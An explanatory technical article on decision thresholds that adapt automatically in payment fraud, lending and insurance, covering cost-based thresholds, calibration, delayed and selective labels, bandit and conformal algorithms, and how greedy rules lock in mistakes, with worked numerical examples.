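# Exploration and feedback risks in decision thresholds that adapt automatically

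## How a decision threshold works and which outcomes it hides

Many organisations let software choose between two actions in each case, such as approving or blocking a card payment, granting or refusing a loan, or paying an insurance claim or sending it to an investigator. A statistical model usually turns the facts of the case into a numerical score, and a rule compares that score with a decision threshold, which is the score at which the system switches from one action to the other. At the payment company Adyen, for example, the software blocks a payment before authorisation if its risk exceeds the current threshold. Adyen's *How do I adjust my fraud risk blocking threshold?* explains how a merchant can change it manually.

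An adaptive threshold is one that an algorithm adjusts during use, based on the outcomes it observes. Stripe's *Radar risk settings* describes a commercial system of roughly this kind. The merchant chooses a preference between strict screening and maximum revenue, and Stripe's fraud software then manages the block threshold and adapts its controls to fraud patterns. This saves people much manual tuning. But the threshold also determines which payments go through, and a blocked payment produces no outcome for the algorithm to learn from.

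### Setting a threshold from costs

The examples from here on use an invented payment processor with round figures. It handles 1,000,000 payments a month. Each fraudulent payment it approves costs it $200, and each good payment it blocks costs it $20 in lost fees, complaints and departing customers. A model estimates p, the probability of fraud, for each payment.

If the processor approves the payment, it loses 200p dollars on average. If it blocks the payment, it loses 20(1 - p). It should therefore block when

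200p > 20(1 - p), that is, when p > 20/220, or about 9.1%.

At that threshold, a payment is ten times more likely to be good than fraudulent, yet blocking it is no worse than approving it. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, made the same point about large card transactions, which a bank can rationally refuse even when they are most likely legitimate. Elkan's general formula depends only on how much more it costs to block a good payment than to approve it, and how much more it costs to approve a fraud than to block it. The threshold is the first difference divided by the sum of the two. The $20 and the $200 are these differences, so each compares the wrong action with the right one for the same payment.

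It is easy to get this accounting wrong. Elkan gives the example of a German credit dataset whose published costs were 5 for lending to a bad customer, 1 for refusing a good one, and 0 for either correct decision. If the bank lends to one good and one bad customer and refuses one of each, it ends 4 down. If it makes four loans and all are repaid, it ends 4 up. The gap is 8, but the published costs make it 6. The threshold is one in six either way, so the mistake can go unnoticed until someone adds up the totals.

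A single threshold is also a simplification, because the cost of a fraud usually depends on the size of the payment. Probabl's *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics*, a tutorial built on 284,807 real card payments, assumes a 2% commission on good payments, a €10 cost for refusing a good payment, and a loss of the full amount plus €20 for each approved fraud. Under these assumptions, the best threshold falls from about 33% for the smallest payments to about 2% for the largest, and at €100 it is again 9.1% (12/132). Approving everything earned about €216,500 on the half of the data held back for testing. Adding a model with the default threshold of 50% raised this to €235,200, and tuning the threshold to 3% raised it to €238,100. Most of the gain came from adding the model, but these differences are rough because the whole dataset contains only 492 frauds.

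Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, a system in production at Amazon, derive a similar curve for orders that the company can either pass or investigate. Their rule passes an order of value v when its fraud probability is below

1 - (vd - c) / (v(m + d) + f),

where m is the profit margin, d the share of the order's value lost to a missed fraud, c the cost of an investigation and f the cost of annoying an honest customer. For very expensive orders the limit settles at m/(m + d), which is 10% for a retailer with a 10% margin and d at 0.9.

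Other firms set the threshold by how many cases they can act on. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system at Ant International that intervenes on the riskiest 0.5% of traffic, because every intervention adds friction for legitimate users. A firm that can inspect only a fixed share of transactions should consider their amounts as well as their probability of fraud. *Value Detection Rate* (Dervovic, Amiri and Cashmore, 2023) caught more fraudulent money on two public datasets by ranking transactions by probability multiplied by amount than by probability alone.

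Human review adds a second threshold. If a faultless review cost the illustrative processor $5, then by the formula in *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) it should approve below 2.5%, review between 2.5% and 75%, and block above 75%. Without review, it should approve below 9.1% and block above that.

Suppose 20,000 payments a month score above the threshold and 60% of them are fraud. The processor stops 12,000 frauds, which would have cost $2.4 million, and turns away 8,000 good payments at a cost of $160,000. Blocking these payments is clearly worthwhile on average. But a payment just above the threshold has only a 9.1% chance of being fraud, and a small change to the threshold affects only payments that score near it.

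### Calibration

The derivation assumes that p is a calibrated probability, meaning that about 9% of the payments to which the model assigns a 9% chance of fraud turn out to be fraud, and likewise at every other value. If the model states twice the true risk near the threshold, a payment rated at 9.1% has a true risk of about 4.5%. Approving that payment would lose about $9 on average and blocking it loses about $19, so the processor loses an extra $10 or so each time it blocks one.

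Calibration is a property of groups of cases. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) points out that a well-calibrated model can give an easy case and a hard case the same 70%, and calibration alone cannot distinguish them. Whether a model appears calibrated also depends on which group is checked. In an example from *One Probability, Two Roles* (2026), a model forecasts 10% for cases where the true rate is 20%, and 90% where it is 80%. Both forecasts are wrong, but the errors cancel in the overall average. The same paper applies this to a payment processor with a moving threshold, whose scores may be calibrated overall but not for a particular country or type of merchant. Last month's check may also no longer apply once the threshold, the verification process or the model has changed.

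The processor cannot check calibration above the threshold because it has no outcomes there to compare with the scores.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A cardholder can dispute a payment they did not make, and a successful dispute takes the money back from the merchant. This reversal, called a chargeback, is how the illustrative processor learns that it approved a fraud, and it takes about 60 days. According to the payments vendor PaymentCloud, US law gives cardholders at least 60 days to dispute a charge, and Visa gives them 120.

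Sixty days is a reasonable approximation, but some chargebacks arrive later. For payments made in April and May 2026, Han and colleagues found that 64% of the chargebacks observed by late October had arrived within 30 days, 85% within 60, 94% within 90 and 99% within 119. A processor that finalized its labels at day 60 would count about one in seven of these frauds as good payments. Butler and colleagues also note that some orders reported as fraud are not fraud.

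*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the wait between a decision and its outcome the blind period. With a 60-day delay, the illustrative processor always has about two million payments in the blind period, including blocked payments, whose outcomes it will never see. If the processor changes the threshold today, the first chargebacks from the change arrive in two months.

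Waiting longer does not reveal whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. In a sample record in Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, the software has blocked a payment with a risk score of 92, and the network status is "not_sent_to_network". No money moved, so no chargeback can follow, whether or not the customer was a thief. In the illustration, 60% of blocked payments are fraudulent, but the processor does not know this. Its staff could estimate the share by averaging the scores, but they could not check the estimate against outcomes. Some honest customers will complain, and a merchant who knows that a payment was legitimate can have the block lifted, but the customers who complain may differ from those who shop elsewhere.

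Researchers call such outcomes selective labels because they are recorded only for cases that received a certain decision. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the term is usually traced to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues whose main example was bail. A court can see whether a released defendant returns for trial, but not what a detained defendant would have done. Deciding whether to block a payment gives one-sided feedback, a form of selective labels in which one of two actions reveals the true outcome and the other reveals nothing.

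An insurer investigates only the claims it finds suspicious, so it doesn't learn whether the claims it pays without investigation were honest. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies the medical version of this problem, in which only tested patients have a known diagnosis and everyone else is recorded as healthy. This is worse than leaving the untested patients' diagnoses blank. If doctors test women less often than men for a disease, a model trained on such records will underestimate the risk for women and may recommend even fewer tests for them. An insurer introduces the same error into its data if it records every uninvestigated claim as honest.

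| Decision | Action that reveals the truth | Action that hides it | Mistake that stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment | Approve | Block | Blocking a good payment |
| Loan | Lend | Refuse | Refusing someone who would have repaid |
| Bail | Release | Detain | Detaining someone who would have returned to court |
| Insurance claim | Investigate | Pay without investigation | Paying a fraudulent claim |
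| Diagnosis | Test | Do not test | Missing an illness |

The last column matters most when an algorithm adjusts the threshold. If the payment processor is too lenient, it receives chargebacks with dollar amounts, but it has few records of its mistakes when it is too strict. The insurer has records of needless investigations but not of the frauds it missed. A rule that responds only to recorded mistakes will therefore tend to block more payments and investigate fewer claims.

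The amount of outcome information a threshold hides depends on the available actions, not on the score. Amazon's choice between passing and investigating hides less than a choice between passing and blocking, because an investigator can usually learn something about the outcome.

### Drift, retraining and moving the threshold

Thresholds need adjusting mainly because of drift, a change over time in the cases or in how their features relate to outcomes. Solozobov separates three forms. First, the mix of payments can change, for instance when a new group of merchants joins, which the processor can detect without outcomes. Second, the overall rate of fraud can change, which the processor can partly detect without outcomes. Third, the same kind of payment can become riskier, which the processor can detect only from outcomes. In tests with artificial drift on about 590,000 transactions, Solozobov's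 label-free monitoring caught every case in which the features shifted but missed the drift that left them unchanged, which is the kind fraudsters produce when they imitate ordinary customers.

A processor can respond by retraining the model or by moving the threshold, and people often confuse the two. Retraining fits the model again on newer data, so the same payment may get a different score. Moving the threshold changes the score at which the system blocks a payment, but not the scores themselves. For example, a customer's payment with a score of 8% passes a threshold of 9.1%, but the processor would block it if retraining raised the score to 10% or if the threshold dropped to 7%.

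Retraining the model and moving the threshold sometimes have the same effect. Elkan showed how to convert a probability from one fraud rate to another, provided that frauds and good payments each look the way they did before. Each payment's odds of fraud then rise in proportion to the overall odds. If the overall odds double, a payment that the old model put at 1 to 20 is now at 1 to 10, which is exactly the cost-based threshold. The processor can retrain the model so that it scores this payment at 9.1%, or keep the old model and lower the threshold to 1/21, about 4.8%. Either way, it blocks the same payments. When the pattern of fraud itself changes, moving the threshold can't replace retraining, because the old model ranks payments in the wrong order.

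Retraining a model can also change the effect of a threshold that stays the same. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a card-fraud model with uneven raw scores: a threshold of 0.02 flagged about 0.1% of good payments, and a threshold of 0.999 still flagged about 0.01%. A new model will space its scores differently, so an unchanged threshold will flag a different share of payments. Berlin refits a conversion after each retraining so that a converted score of 0.5 always corresponds to flagging 0.1% of good cases. This keeps the burden on honest customers steady, which is a different aim from minimising cost. If fraud doubles, the lowest-cost threshold changes but the converted one does not. The conversion also needs a representative sample of good cases, including high-scoring ones, which a processor lacks if it blocks high-scoring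 payments.

### Learning from one's own decisions

Some systems use a contextual bandit, a method that learns directly which action to take. It sees a case's features, picks one action, and learns only how that action turned out. The illustration fits this form if approving a good payment earns $20, approving a fraud loses $200, and blocking counts as zero. The best rule is again to block when the probability of fraud is above 9.1%. But an ordinary bandit learns something from every choice. For example, a website that shows one of two advertisements sees whether the visitor clicks on the one it showed. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, stresses that with selective labels a rejection yields no observation at all.

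A greedy rule always takes the action that currently looks best and never explores on purpose. Exploration means taking an action that currently looks worse in order to learn its result, such as approving a payment with an estimated 30% chance of fraud. If the estimate is right, approving the payment loses $60 on average from fraud and blocking it would lose $14, so exploring costs $46. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action. It includes both the cost of exploring and the losses from good customers whom a greedy rule keeps blocking because of a mistaken estimate. The mistake can persist because blocking prevents the outcomes that would correct it.

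A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's decisions change the data from which it later learns. Selective labels are enough to create one, because the current threshold determines which examples are available for later training. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) adds a second cause, which is that people respond to the decisions, as when loan applicants alter their details to win approval. Decisions can also change the outcome itself. If a high score triggers extra verification that stops some of the fraud, the flagged payments will look safer in the records than they would have been without the check, and a model retrained on those records may stop flagging similar payments.

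## Choosing how the threshold will adapt

An organisation can leave its threshold fixed, have staff recalibrate it on a schedule, let software recalibrate it automatically, or use online learning, in which an algorithm updates its choices as outcomes arrive and sometimes experiments. Each option gives the software more freedom than the one before. How much freedom to give it depends on drift, the number of cases and how long outcomes take to arrive. Delay is the easiest factor to overlook. If chargebacks take two months to arrive, an algorithm that updates every hour is still reacting to fraud from two months ago.

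As a rough guide:

| Option | Drift | Case volume | Outcome delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Over years | Any, even a few hundred a month | Any |
| Scheduled recalibration by staff | Over months | Thousands of outcomes near the threshold | Weeks to months |
| Automatic recalibration | Over weeks, or different in each of many segments | Thousands of outcomes near each threshold | Days to weeks |
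| Online learning | Over days or weeks | Hundreds of thousands | Hours to days |

Low volume favours a fixed threshold because small samples are noisy. To check, to within one percentage point, whether cases scored at about 9% are fraud 9% of the time, an organisation needs about 3,100 outcomes from such cases. An insurer with 200 borderline claims a month would need more than 15 months to collect them, and if it moved its threshold sooner, it would mostly be reacting to chance.

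The illustrative processor has enough payments for staff to recalibrate every month, using payments that are at least 60 days old. By contrast, *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (Shen and Kurshan, 2020) reports that banks typically choose a new alert threshold only when they retrain the scoring model, every few years. When they recalibrate, staff can also allow for things that the figures do not explain, such as a merchant's sale or a broken data feed.

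Automatic recalibration is attractive when a payment processor keeps separate thresholds for hundreds of countries and merchant types, too many for its staff to review. The simplest version refits the model and the threshold to recent approved payments. Valdrighi and colleagues call training only on accepted cases the naive solution, because the previous threshold selected those cases.

Another version adapts without waiting for outcomes. The software averages the fraud probabilities of recent payments, treats the result as the new fraud rate, and converts the threshold with Elkan's formula. It can respond within hours, but it cannot correct for a change in the pattern of fraud itself. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) warns that a feedback loop can also arise when the software labels cases itself. The current threshold affects the estimated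 fraud rate, which sets the next threshold. If a lower threshold leads the software to count more payments as fraud, the estimated rate rises and the threshold drops again. The paper's algorithm dampens this loop by adding a second estimate of the rate that does not depend on the model's confidence.

### An early experiment with bank alerts

Shen and Kurshan's study is an early attempt to adapt the threshold with a learned policy, and its results also show how much ordinary recalibration can achieve. They used about 724,000 card transactions from 2016. In the study, a bank sends an alert when a transaction scores above the threshold, and the customer or a fraud specialist then confirms whether the transaction is genuine. The bank can handle 500 alerts a day and drops the rest.

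The researchers trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run reward of each action. Every hour it picked one of eleven thresholds, from 56 to 66 on a score that runs from 1 to 99. It based the choice on the hour, the value of the fraud caught and missed, the capacity already used and the current threshold. Its reward was the dollar value of fraud caught minus fraud missed, multiplied by the hour of the day to keep it from using up the day's capacity in the morning. They trained it on data from March to September and tested it on data from October to December.

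Over the three test months, the network saved a net $334,158 (fraud caught minus fraud missed), 5.3% more than the $317,247 saved by the best fixed threshold. Shen and Kurshan report an average improvement of 6%, which matches the gap in percentage points when every policy is compared with the weakest of the eleven thresholds. By the end of December, the network had also produced 7.5% fewer surplus or missing alerts than the best fixed threshold.

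The best fixed threshold fell during the year, from 63 in March and April to 61 in July and August and 60 in September. A bank that kept March's threshold would have saved $296,710 in the test period. Switching to September's threshold would have raised those savings by 6.9%, more than the network added on top of that. A bank that had to wait two months for outcomes would have used July's threshold of 61 and still saved within $20 of what the best fixed threshold would have saved.

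The experiment only replayed old transactions, assumed that 90% of alerts received a response within an hour, and did not penalize alerts on honest customers. The learned policy resembled a simple timetable, with higher thresholds early and late in the day and lower ones during business hours, but the study did not compare it with one. The results also provide little evidence about blocking, because a block, unlike an alert, does not quickly reveal whether a transaction was fraudulent.

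### Treating each threshold as an action

Another way to learn online is to choose a short list of candidate thresholds and treat each one as an action with its own average profit. This is a multi-armed bandit, which is simpler than a contextual bandit because it ignores the features of each case. The algorithm uses one threshold for a while, records the profit, and gradually chooses the thresholds that earn most more often.

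Suppose the example processor has tried three thresholds and calculated each one's average profit per payment after overheads. A common rule adds a bonus to each average, which shrinks as that threshold gets more trials, and then uses the threshold with the highest total. Here the bonus is 4 divided by the square root of the threshold's number of trials.

| Threshold | Trials | Average profit | Bonus | Total |
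|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 10,000 | $1.80 | $0.04 | $1.84 |
| 9% | 10,000 | $1.90 | $0.04 | $1.94 |
| 12% | 400 | $1.85 | $0.20 | $2.05 |

The rule tries 12% even though 9% has the higher average, because 400 payments give only a rough estimate of what 12% would earn in the long run. If the average at 12% stayed at $1.85, its total would fall below $1.94 after about 1,600 more payments and the rule would return to 9%. The processor handles that many payments in a little over an hour, but their chargebacks take two months to arrive. Without a cap on the size of the trial, the rule would apply 12% to about two million payments before the first results came in.

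The multiplier of 4 is also too small for a business like this one. An approved fraud leaves the processor $220 worse off than an approved good payment, so one extra fraud among 400 payments changes their average by 55 cents. If one approved payment in 200 is fraudulent, a multiplier of about 16 would cover only one standard deviation of chance variation. The rule would still choose 12%, but the five-cent difference between 9% and 12% in the table is too small to distinguish from chance with the data so far.

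These figures are calculated as if each of the three thresholds had to be tested on its own payments, which wastes information. When the processor uses the 12% threshold, it approves every payment that scores below 12% and eventually sees how each one turned out. It can then work out what it would have earned at 9% or 6% by leaving out the payments those thresholds would have blocked. When it uses the 6% threshold, it never sees the outcome of a payment that scores 7% or 10%, so it can't work out what it would have earned at a more lenient threshold.

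| Threshold in use | Outcome of a payment scoring 5% | 7% | 10% | Thresholds it can evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | Seen | Seen | Seen | 12%, 9%, 6% |
| 9% | Seen | Seen | Hidden | 9%, 6% |
| 6% | Seen | Hidden | Hidden | 6% |

So in the example, the processor actually has 20,400 observations for the 6% threshold, 10,400 for 9%, and 400 for 12%. It gathers information about strict thresholds whichever threshold it uses, but about lenient ones only when it uses them.

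Zhao and Chen (2019), in *Stochastic One-Sided Full-Information Bandit*, built an algorithm around this asymmetry. In their example, an auction seller sets a minimum price and sees only the bids above it, so a low minimum reveals what every higher one would have earned. The algorithm starts with all the candidate minimums and always uses the most revealing one that remains. After each round, it drops any candidate whose average earnings have fallen too far behind the best. A payment processor using this method would start with the most lenient threshold and tighten it only when that threshold's average result had fallen too far behind the best.

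Over a million rounds, increasing the number of candidate thresholds in this design from 3 to 300 raises Zhao and Chen's bound on regret by only about 8%, whereas the usual bound for a bandit that tests each threshold separately would rise tenfold. But the bound allows for the worst possible spread of rewards. With stakes of $220, their rule would need about 400 million payments to discard a threshold that earns ten cents less than the best, which is more than 30 years of the illustrative processor's traffic.

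The processor can do much better by comparing thresholds on the same payments. Moving from 9% to 12% changes the decision only for payments that score between the two. Suppose there are 3,000 of these a month and their true risk averages 10.5%. Approving them all for one month costs about $9,300 on average compared with blocking them. Two months later, the processor knows their average value to within about $2.40, which is probably enough to distinguish a loss of $3.10 per payment from breaking even. A processor choosing among a few thresholds may need no online learning beyond a planned comparison like this.

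### Holding an error rate steady

Some organisations have no reliable profit figure to maximise and want to keep an error rate, such as the share of approved payments that turn out to be fraud, at a set level. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that choose a threshold so that a stated error rate holds even if the underlying model is poor. Adaptive versions move the threshold as outcomes arrive.

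*Online selective conformal inference* (2025) describes a rule that needs outcomes only for the cases it selects. Applied to payments, it would approve a payment if its estimated probability of being good exceeds a threshold. With a target of 1% fraud among approved payments, each approved payment that proves good lowers the threshold by 0.01 of a step, and each that proves fraudulent raises it by 0.99 of a step. These movements cancel when one approved payment in 100 is fraudulent. The step shrinks over time.

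This rule is simple to run, but it controls the average fraud rate among approved payments, while the cost-based threshold of 9.1% depends on the payments at the margin. If most payments are very safe, the processor could approve some with a 50% chance of fraud and still meet a 1% average. The rule also depends on continued approvals. If a run of frauds raised the minimum score for approval above every payment's score, the processor would approve nothing and have no new outcomes to use in lowering it.

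Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, studied how selective feedback biases such methods. One of their tasks was document search, where the system shows every document that scores above a threshold and the user can point to the right one only if it is on the list. If the algorithm ignores the searches where the right document was not on the list, it overestimates how high the right documents score. It then raises the threshold and leaves the right document off the list more often.

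One cautious algorithm starts with a threshold so low that it shows everything. When the right document is not among those shown, the algorithm records that document's score as equal to the current threshold. It then adds a safety margin to the estimated failure rate, raises the threshold only if the total is still within the permitted rate, and never lowers it. In a run of 10,000 cases with a permitted failure rate of 10%, the margin alone exceeds 10% until about the 920th case, so the algorithm shows everything until then. In tests on document search, image classification and auctions, a greedy rule and a standard adaptive conformal method both missed the 90% success target on all three tasks, while the cautious algorithm met it.

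The guarantee requires that cases keep coming from the same distribution. If they change so that a looser threshold is needed, a threshold that can only tighten cannot recover. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) removes that assumption. Its algorithm treats each candidate threshold as an action and picks one at random, giving more weight to those that have done well. The paper's guarantee holds even against an opponent who reacts to the algorithm's earlier choices, as a fraudster might. The algorithm can score every threshold when the right answer is on the list, and when the answer is missing it can still count a miss against every stricter threshold. In experiments with both stable and shifting data, the method performed nearly as well as one that is always given the right answer.

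The algorithm in *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, 2026) needs even less information, only whether the chosen action succeeded and what it cost. It keeps a running balance that rises after failures and falls after successes, and a higher balance makes it choose safer and costlier actions. Many similar algorithms cap this balance, which erases part of the record of past failures, but this one leaves it uncapped. If the balance gets too high, the algorithm takes an action certain to succeed, and if it gets too low, one certain to fail. This keeps the long-run success rate on target for any sequence of cases, including one that drifts.

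Hitting a target rate is not enough on its own. Ge and colleagues point out that a system could reach a 90% target by showing every possible answer nine times in ten and no answer the tenth time. The methods of Yang and of Gollapudi therefore also penalise large or costly answers.

All three methods rely on the algorithm learning when it has failed, but a payment processor does not find out which of the payments it blocked were good. Gollapudi's method would also need an action that always fails, and approving every payment does not qualify because not every payment is fraudulent. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) covers a harder case in which ordinary decisions reveal nothing, but the algorithm can give up the reward on a case to learn the truth. This is similar to sending a payment to a reliable reviewer, and it shows how every threshold would have done on that case.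 Learning is slower because regret grows with the number of cases to the power of two-thirds, compared with the square root in easier settings. At a million cases, regret is on the order of 10,000 units instead of 1,000. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) works on the related problem of learning from partial feedback when a system should decline to answer.

### Choosing an action for each payment

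A contextual bandit uses each payment's features to estimate the reward of approving, reviewing or blocking it, then picks one of these actions without using a list of thresholds. It can therefore treat a $10 payment from a regular customer differently from a $900 payment in a new market, even if both have the same fraud score. But staff no longer have a single number to inspect, and the algorithm must estimate many more quantities.

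With the same payoffs as before, where blocking is worth zero and a faultless review costs $5, a payment with a 30% chance of fraud is worth -$46 if approved, $9 if reviewed and zero if blocked. At a 90% chance, the values are -$178, -$3 and zero. Four well-known algorithms would use estimates like these differently.

Epsilon-greedy is the simplest way to explore. With probability 1 - ε it takes the action with the highest estimated reward, and with probability ε it picks an action at random. It works with any model, which is why it is popular in industry, according to *Contextual Bandits in Payment Processing* (Vangara and Egg, 2025). But it explores hopeless cases as often as doubtful ones. Suppose the processor only approves or blocks, and ε is 2%, so each action is chosen at random for 1% of payments. Of the 20,000 payments above the threshold, it would approve 200, including 120 frauds,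 at a net cost of $22,400 a month. It would also block 9,800 of the 980,000 payments below the threshold, nearly all of them good, at a cost of somewhat less than $196,000. The random blocks cost far more than the random approvals, and the processor learns nothing from them, so a processor that uses epsilon-greedy should explore only by approving or reviewing.

If ε stays constant, the cost of exploration grows in proportion to the number of payments. A designer can reduce ε over time, but some exploration has to continue if the cases drift.

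LinUCB directs exploration to cases that the algorithm knows little about. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, introduced it for choosing news stories. For each payment it works as follows:

1. It describes the payment as a list of numbers, x.
2. For each action it keeps a matrix A and a vector b. A starts as the identity matrix and b as zero. Each time the algorithm takes the action, it adds xx' to A and the reward multiplied by x to b.
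3. It calculates the coefficients θ = A⁻¹b and estimates the action's reward as x'θ.
4. It adds a bonus of α√(x'A⁻¹x) to each estimate and takes the action with the highest total.

The square root is large when the algorithm has rarely taken that action on similar payments. In the simplest case, x is a single number that equals 1 for payments from a new market. After 3 approvals, A is 4 and the square root is 1/2, and after 399 approvals it is 1/20. This is almost the same bonus as in the threshold example. If approving one of these payments has an estimated value of -$10 and α is $40, the total after 3 approvals is $10, which is higher than the value of blocking, so the algorithm approves. After 399 approvals, the total is -$8, so it blocks.

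The choice of α strongly affects the cost of exploration. For rewards between 0 and 1, the formal value at 95% confidence is about 2.4, which scales to about $520 when the stakes are $220. At that value, the processor would keep approving these payments until it had seen about 2,700 of them, at a cost of $10 each. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the formal value may be too large in practice and that tuning α may improve results.

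LinUCB assumes that the expected reward is a linear function of the features, but fraud risk rarely is. A designer can partly work around this by using the score p as a feature. If p is calibrated, the value of approving is 20 - 220p, which is linear in p. The assumption becomes less accurate if the calibration is poor.

On more than 33 million events from Yahoo's front page, LinUCB earned 12.5% more clicks than a bandit that ignored the reader's features. Clicks arrive almost at once, but if the processor waits 60 days for payment outcomes before updating A, the bonus does not shrink and the algorithm approves every payment from the new market for two months. To avoid this, the processor can keep two copies of A. It can update the copy used for the bonus at each decision, because that copy depends only on the features. The copy used for the estimate should include only payments whose outcomes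 are known.

Thompson sampling uses random draws instead of a bonus. It keeps a probability distribution over the coefficients, draws one set for each payment, and takes the action that looks best under that draw. For the linear model, Li and colleagues note that the coefficients can have a bell-shaped distribution centred on θ with covariance A⁻¹, so the square root in LinUCB's bonus is also the standard deviation of the estimated reward. In the new market, with the same $40 scale, the value of approving has a mean of -$10 and a standard deviation of $20 after 3 approvals. The algorithm approves when the draw puts this value above zero, which happens about 31% of the time. After 399 approvals the standard deviation is $2, and the algorithm almost never approves.

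While outcomes are pending, Thompson sampling approves about a third of these payments, whereas LinUCB without the second matrix approves them all. But Thompson sampling depends on the distribution it samples from, and a bell curve describes payoffs of +$20 and -$200 poorly after only three approvals. For more complicated models, the exact distribution is hard to compute, and Foster and Rakhlin (2020) observe in *Beyond UCB* that the usual approximations lack strong guarantees except in special cases.

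Foster and Rakhlin's own algorithm, SquareCB, needs only a model that predicts rewards. It finds the action with the highest prediction and gives every other action the probability

1 / (μ + γ × gap),

where the gap is how much worse that action looks than the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best action gets the remaining probability. The algorithm then draws an action, observes the reward and updates the model. In the formal version μ is the number of actions, and γ is larger when there are more decisions to come and when the model predicts more accurately.

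This example uses μ = 3 and γ = 1,000, and divides the dollar gaps by 220. For the payment with a 30% chance of fraud, review is the best action. The gap is $9 for blocking and $55 for approving, so SquareCB blocks with a probability of 2.3%, approves with 0.4% and reviews with 97.3%. For the payment with a 90% chance of fraud, blocking is best, and SquareCB approves with a probability of only 0.12%. These approvals cost an average of about 22 cents per payment, compared with $1.78 if epsilon-greedy approved 1% of such payments. SquareCB also records the exact probability with which it chose the action it took, called the propensity. LinUCB cannot usefully record this because it always takes the action with the highest total.

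SquareCB's main assumption, known as realizability, is that some model of the chosen type gives the correct expected reward for every payment and action. Foster and Rakhlin show that performance declines gradually when this is only approximately true. Their version also updates the model after every reward. Adyen, which tried SquareCB on live payments, retrained in batches instead because decision-tree models are hard to update one payment at a time. Vangara and Egg acknowledge that this departs from the theory.

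All four algorithms let the designer decide which actions are worth exploring. The illustrative processor never needs to explore blocking, because blocking has a value of zero by definition. For a payment with a 90% chance of fraud, a review costs $3 more than a block on average, and an approval costs $178 more. If reviewers are usually right, review is therefore a much cheaper way than approval to find out whether the model is wrong about such payments.

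## Checking whether the system can correct its own mistakes

All of these algorithms will misjudge some groups of cases at first, but observing more outcomes usually corrects the estimate. Lock-in occurs when a mistaken estimate leads to decisions that prevent the system from observing the outcomes that would correct it, so the mistake persists. Greedy rules are the most prone to lock-in.

### How a good segment stays blocked

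Suppose the illustrative processor opens 100 new customer segments, such as shoppers in one country who buy from one type of merchant. Each segment brings 1,000 payments a month and has a true fraud rate of 5%. Approving these payments earns $9 each on average (95% of $20 minus 5% of $200), but the processor doesn't know this. It approves the first 20 payments in each segment, waits for the outcomes, and blocks every segment whose observed fraud rate is above 9.1%.

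The processor blocks a segment if it records two frauds in 20 payments, a rate of 10%, but not if it records one, a rate of 5%. The chance of no fraud in 20 payments is 0.95²⁰, or 35.8%, and the chance of exactly one is 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹, or 37.7%, which leaves a 26.4% chance of two or more. The processor therefore blocks about 26 of the 100 segments and gives up about $234,000 a month. Each blocked segment has a recorded fraud rate of at least 10%, and the processor accepts no later payments that could correct that rate.

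If the processor recalculates each segment's rate after every new outcome, some of the other 74 segments will also have a run of bad luck that takes their rate above 9.1%, and the processor will block them the first time this happens. In the long run it blocks about 38 of the 100 segments and never unblocks them.

A segment with a true fraud rate of 15% loses the processor $13 per approval on average. There is a 17.6% chance that the first 20 payments contain no more than one fraud, in which case the processor wrongly keeps approving. As more outcomes arrive, the observed rate moves towards 15%, and on average it crosses 9.1% after about 24 more outcomes. With a 60-day wait for chargebacks, the processor would approve about 2,000 more payments before it saw any of those outcomes, and lose about $26,000. The loss then stops, whereas a good segment of the same size, blocked by mistake, costs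 $9,000 a month and passes $26,000 in the third month.

The asymmetry is reversed for an insurer. Suppose an investigation costs $400 and saves $5,000 when the claim is fraudulent, so investigating pays when the fraud rate is above 8%. The insurer investigates 20 claims of each type, then keeps investigating only the types that look worthwhile.

| Decision | True fraud rate | Mistake after 20 outcomes | Chance of it | Average loss per case | Do outcomes keep arriving? |
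|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 5% | Blocks the segment | 26% | $9 | No |
| Payment | 15% | Keeps approving | 18% | $13 | Yes |
| Claim | 15% | Stops investigating | 18% | $350 | No |
| Claim | 5% | Keeps investigating | 26% | $150 | Yes |

Greedy payment blocking therefore drifts towards refusing too many good customers, and greedy claim investigation drifts towards missing fraud.

Lock-in can also begin with a correct decision. If fraudsters attack a segment for a month and push its fraud rate to 20%, the processor is right to block it. But blocked transactions produce no outcomes, so the processor has no data to show when the attackers have moved on.

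A longer trial prevents most of the expensive mistakes. If the processor waited for 100 outcomes per segment, it would initially block only about 3% of the segments with a 5% fraud rate. It would still block about 28% of the segments with an 8% fraud rate, but approving those earns only $2.40 a payment.

### The conditions for getting stuck

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out exactly when a greedy rule can get stuck on an inferior action. Their key idea is a "decoy", a false account of the rewards in which an inferior action is listed as the best but its own reward is correct. A greedy rule that adopts the decoy takes that action every time, and the results always match its estimate.

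In a segment with 5% fraud, approving earns $9 and blocking earns zero. If the processor wrongly believes the fraud rate is 10%, it expects approving to lose $2. This belief is a decoy because it makes blocking look like the best action and is right that blocking earns zero. A segment with 15% fraud has no decoy. Approving is the worse action there, and after enough approvals the processor learns that approving loses $13, while it already knows that blocking earns zero.

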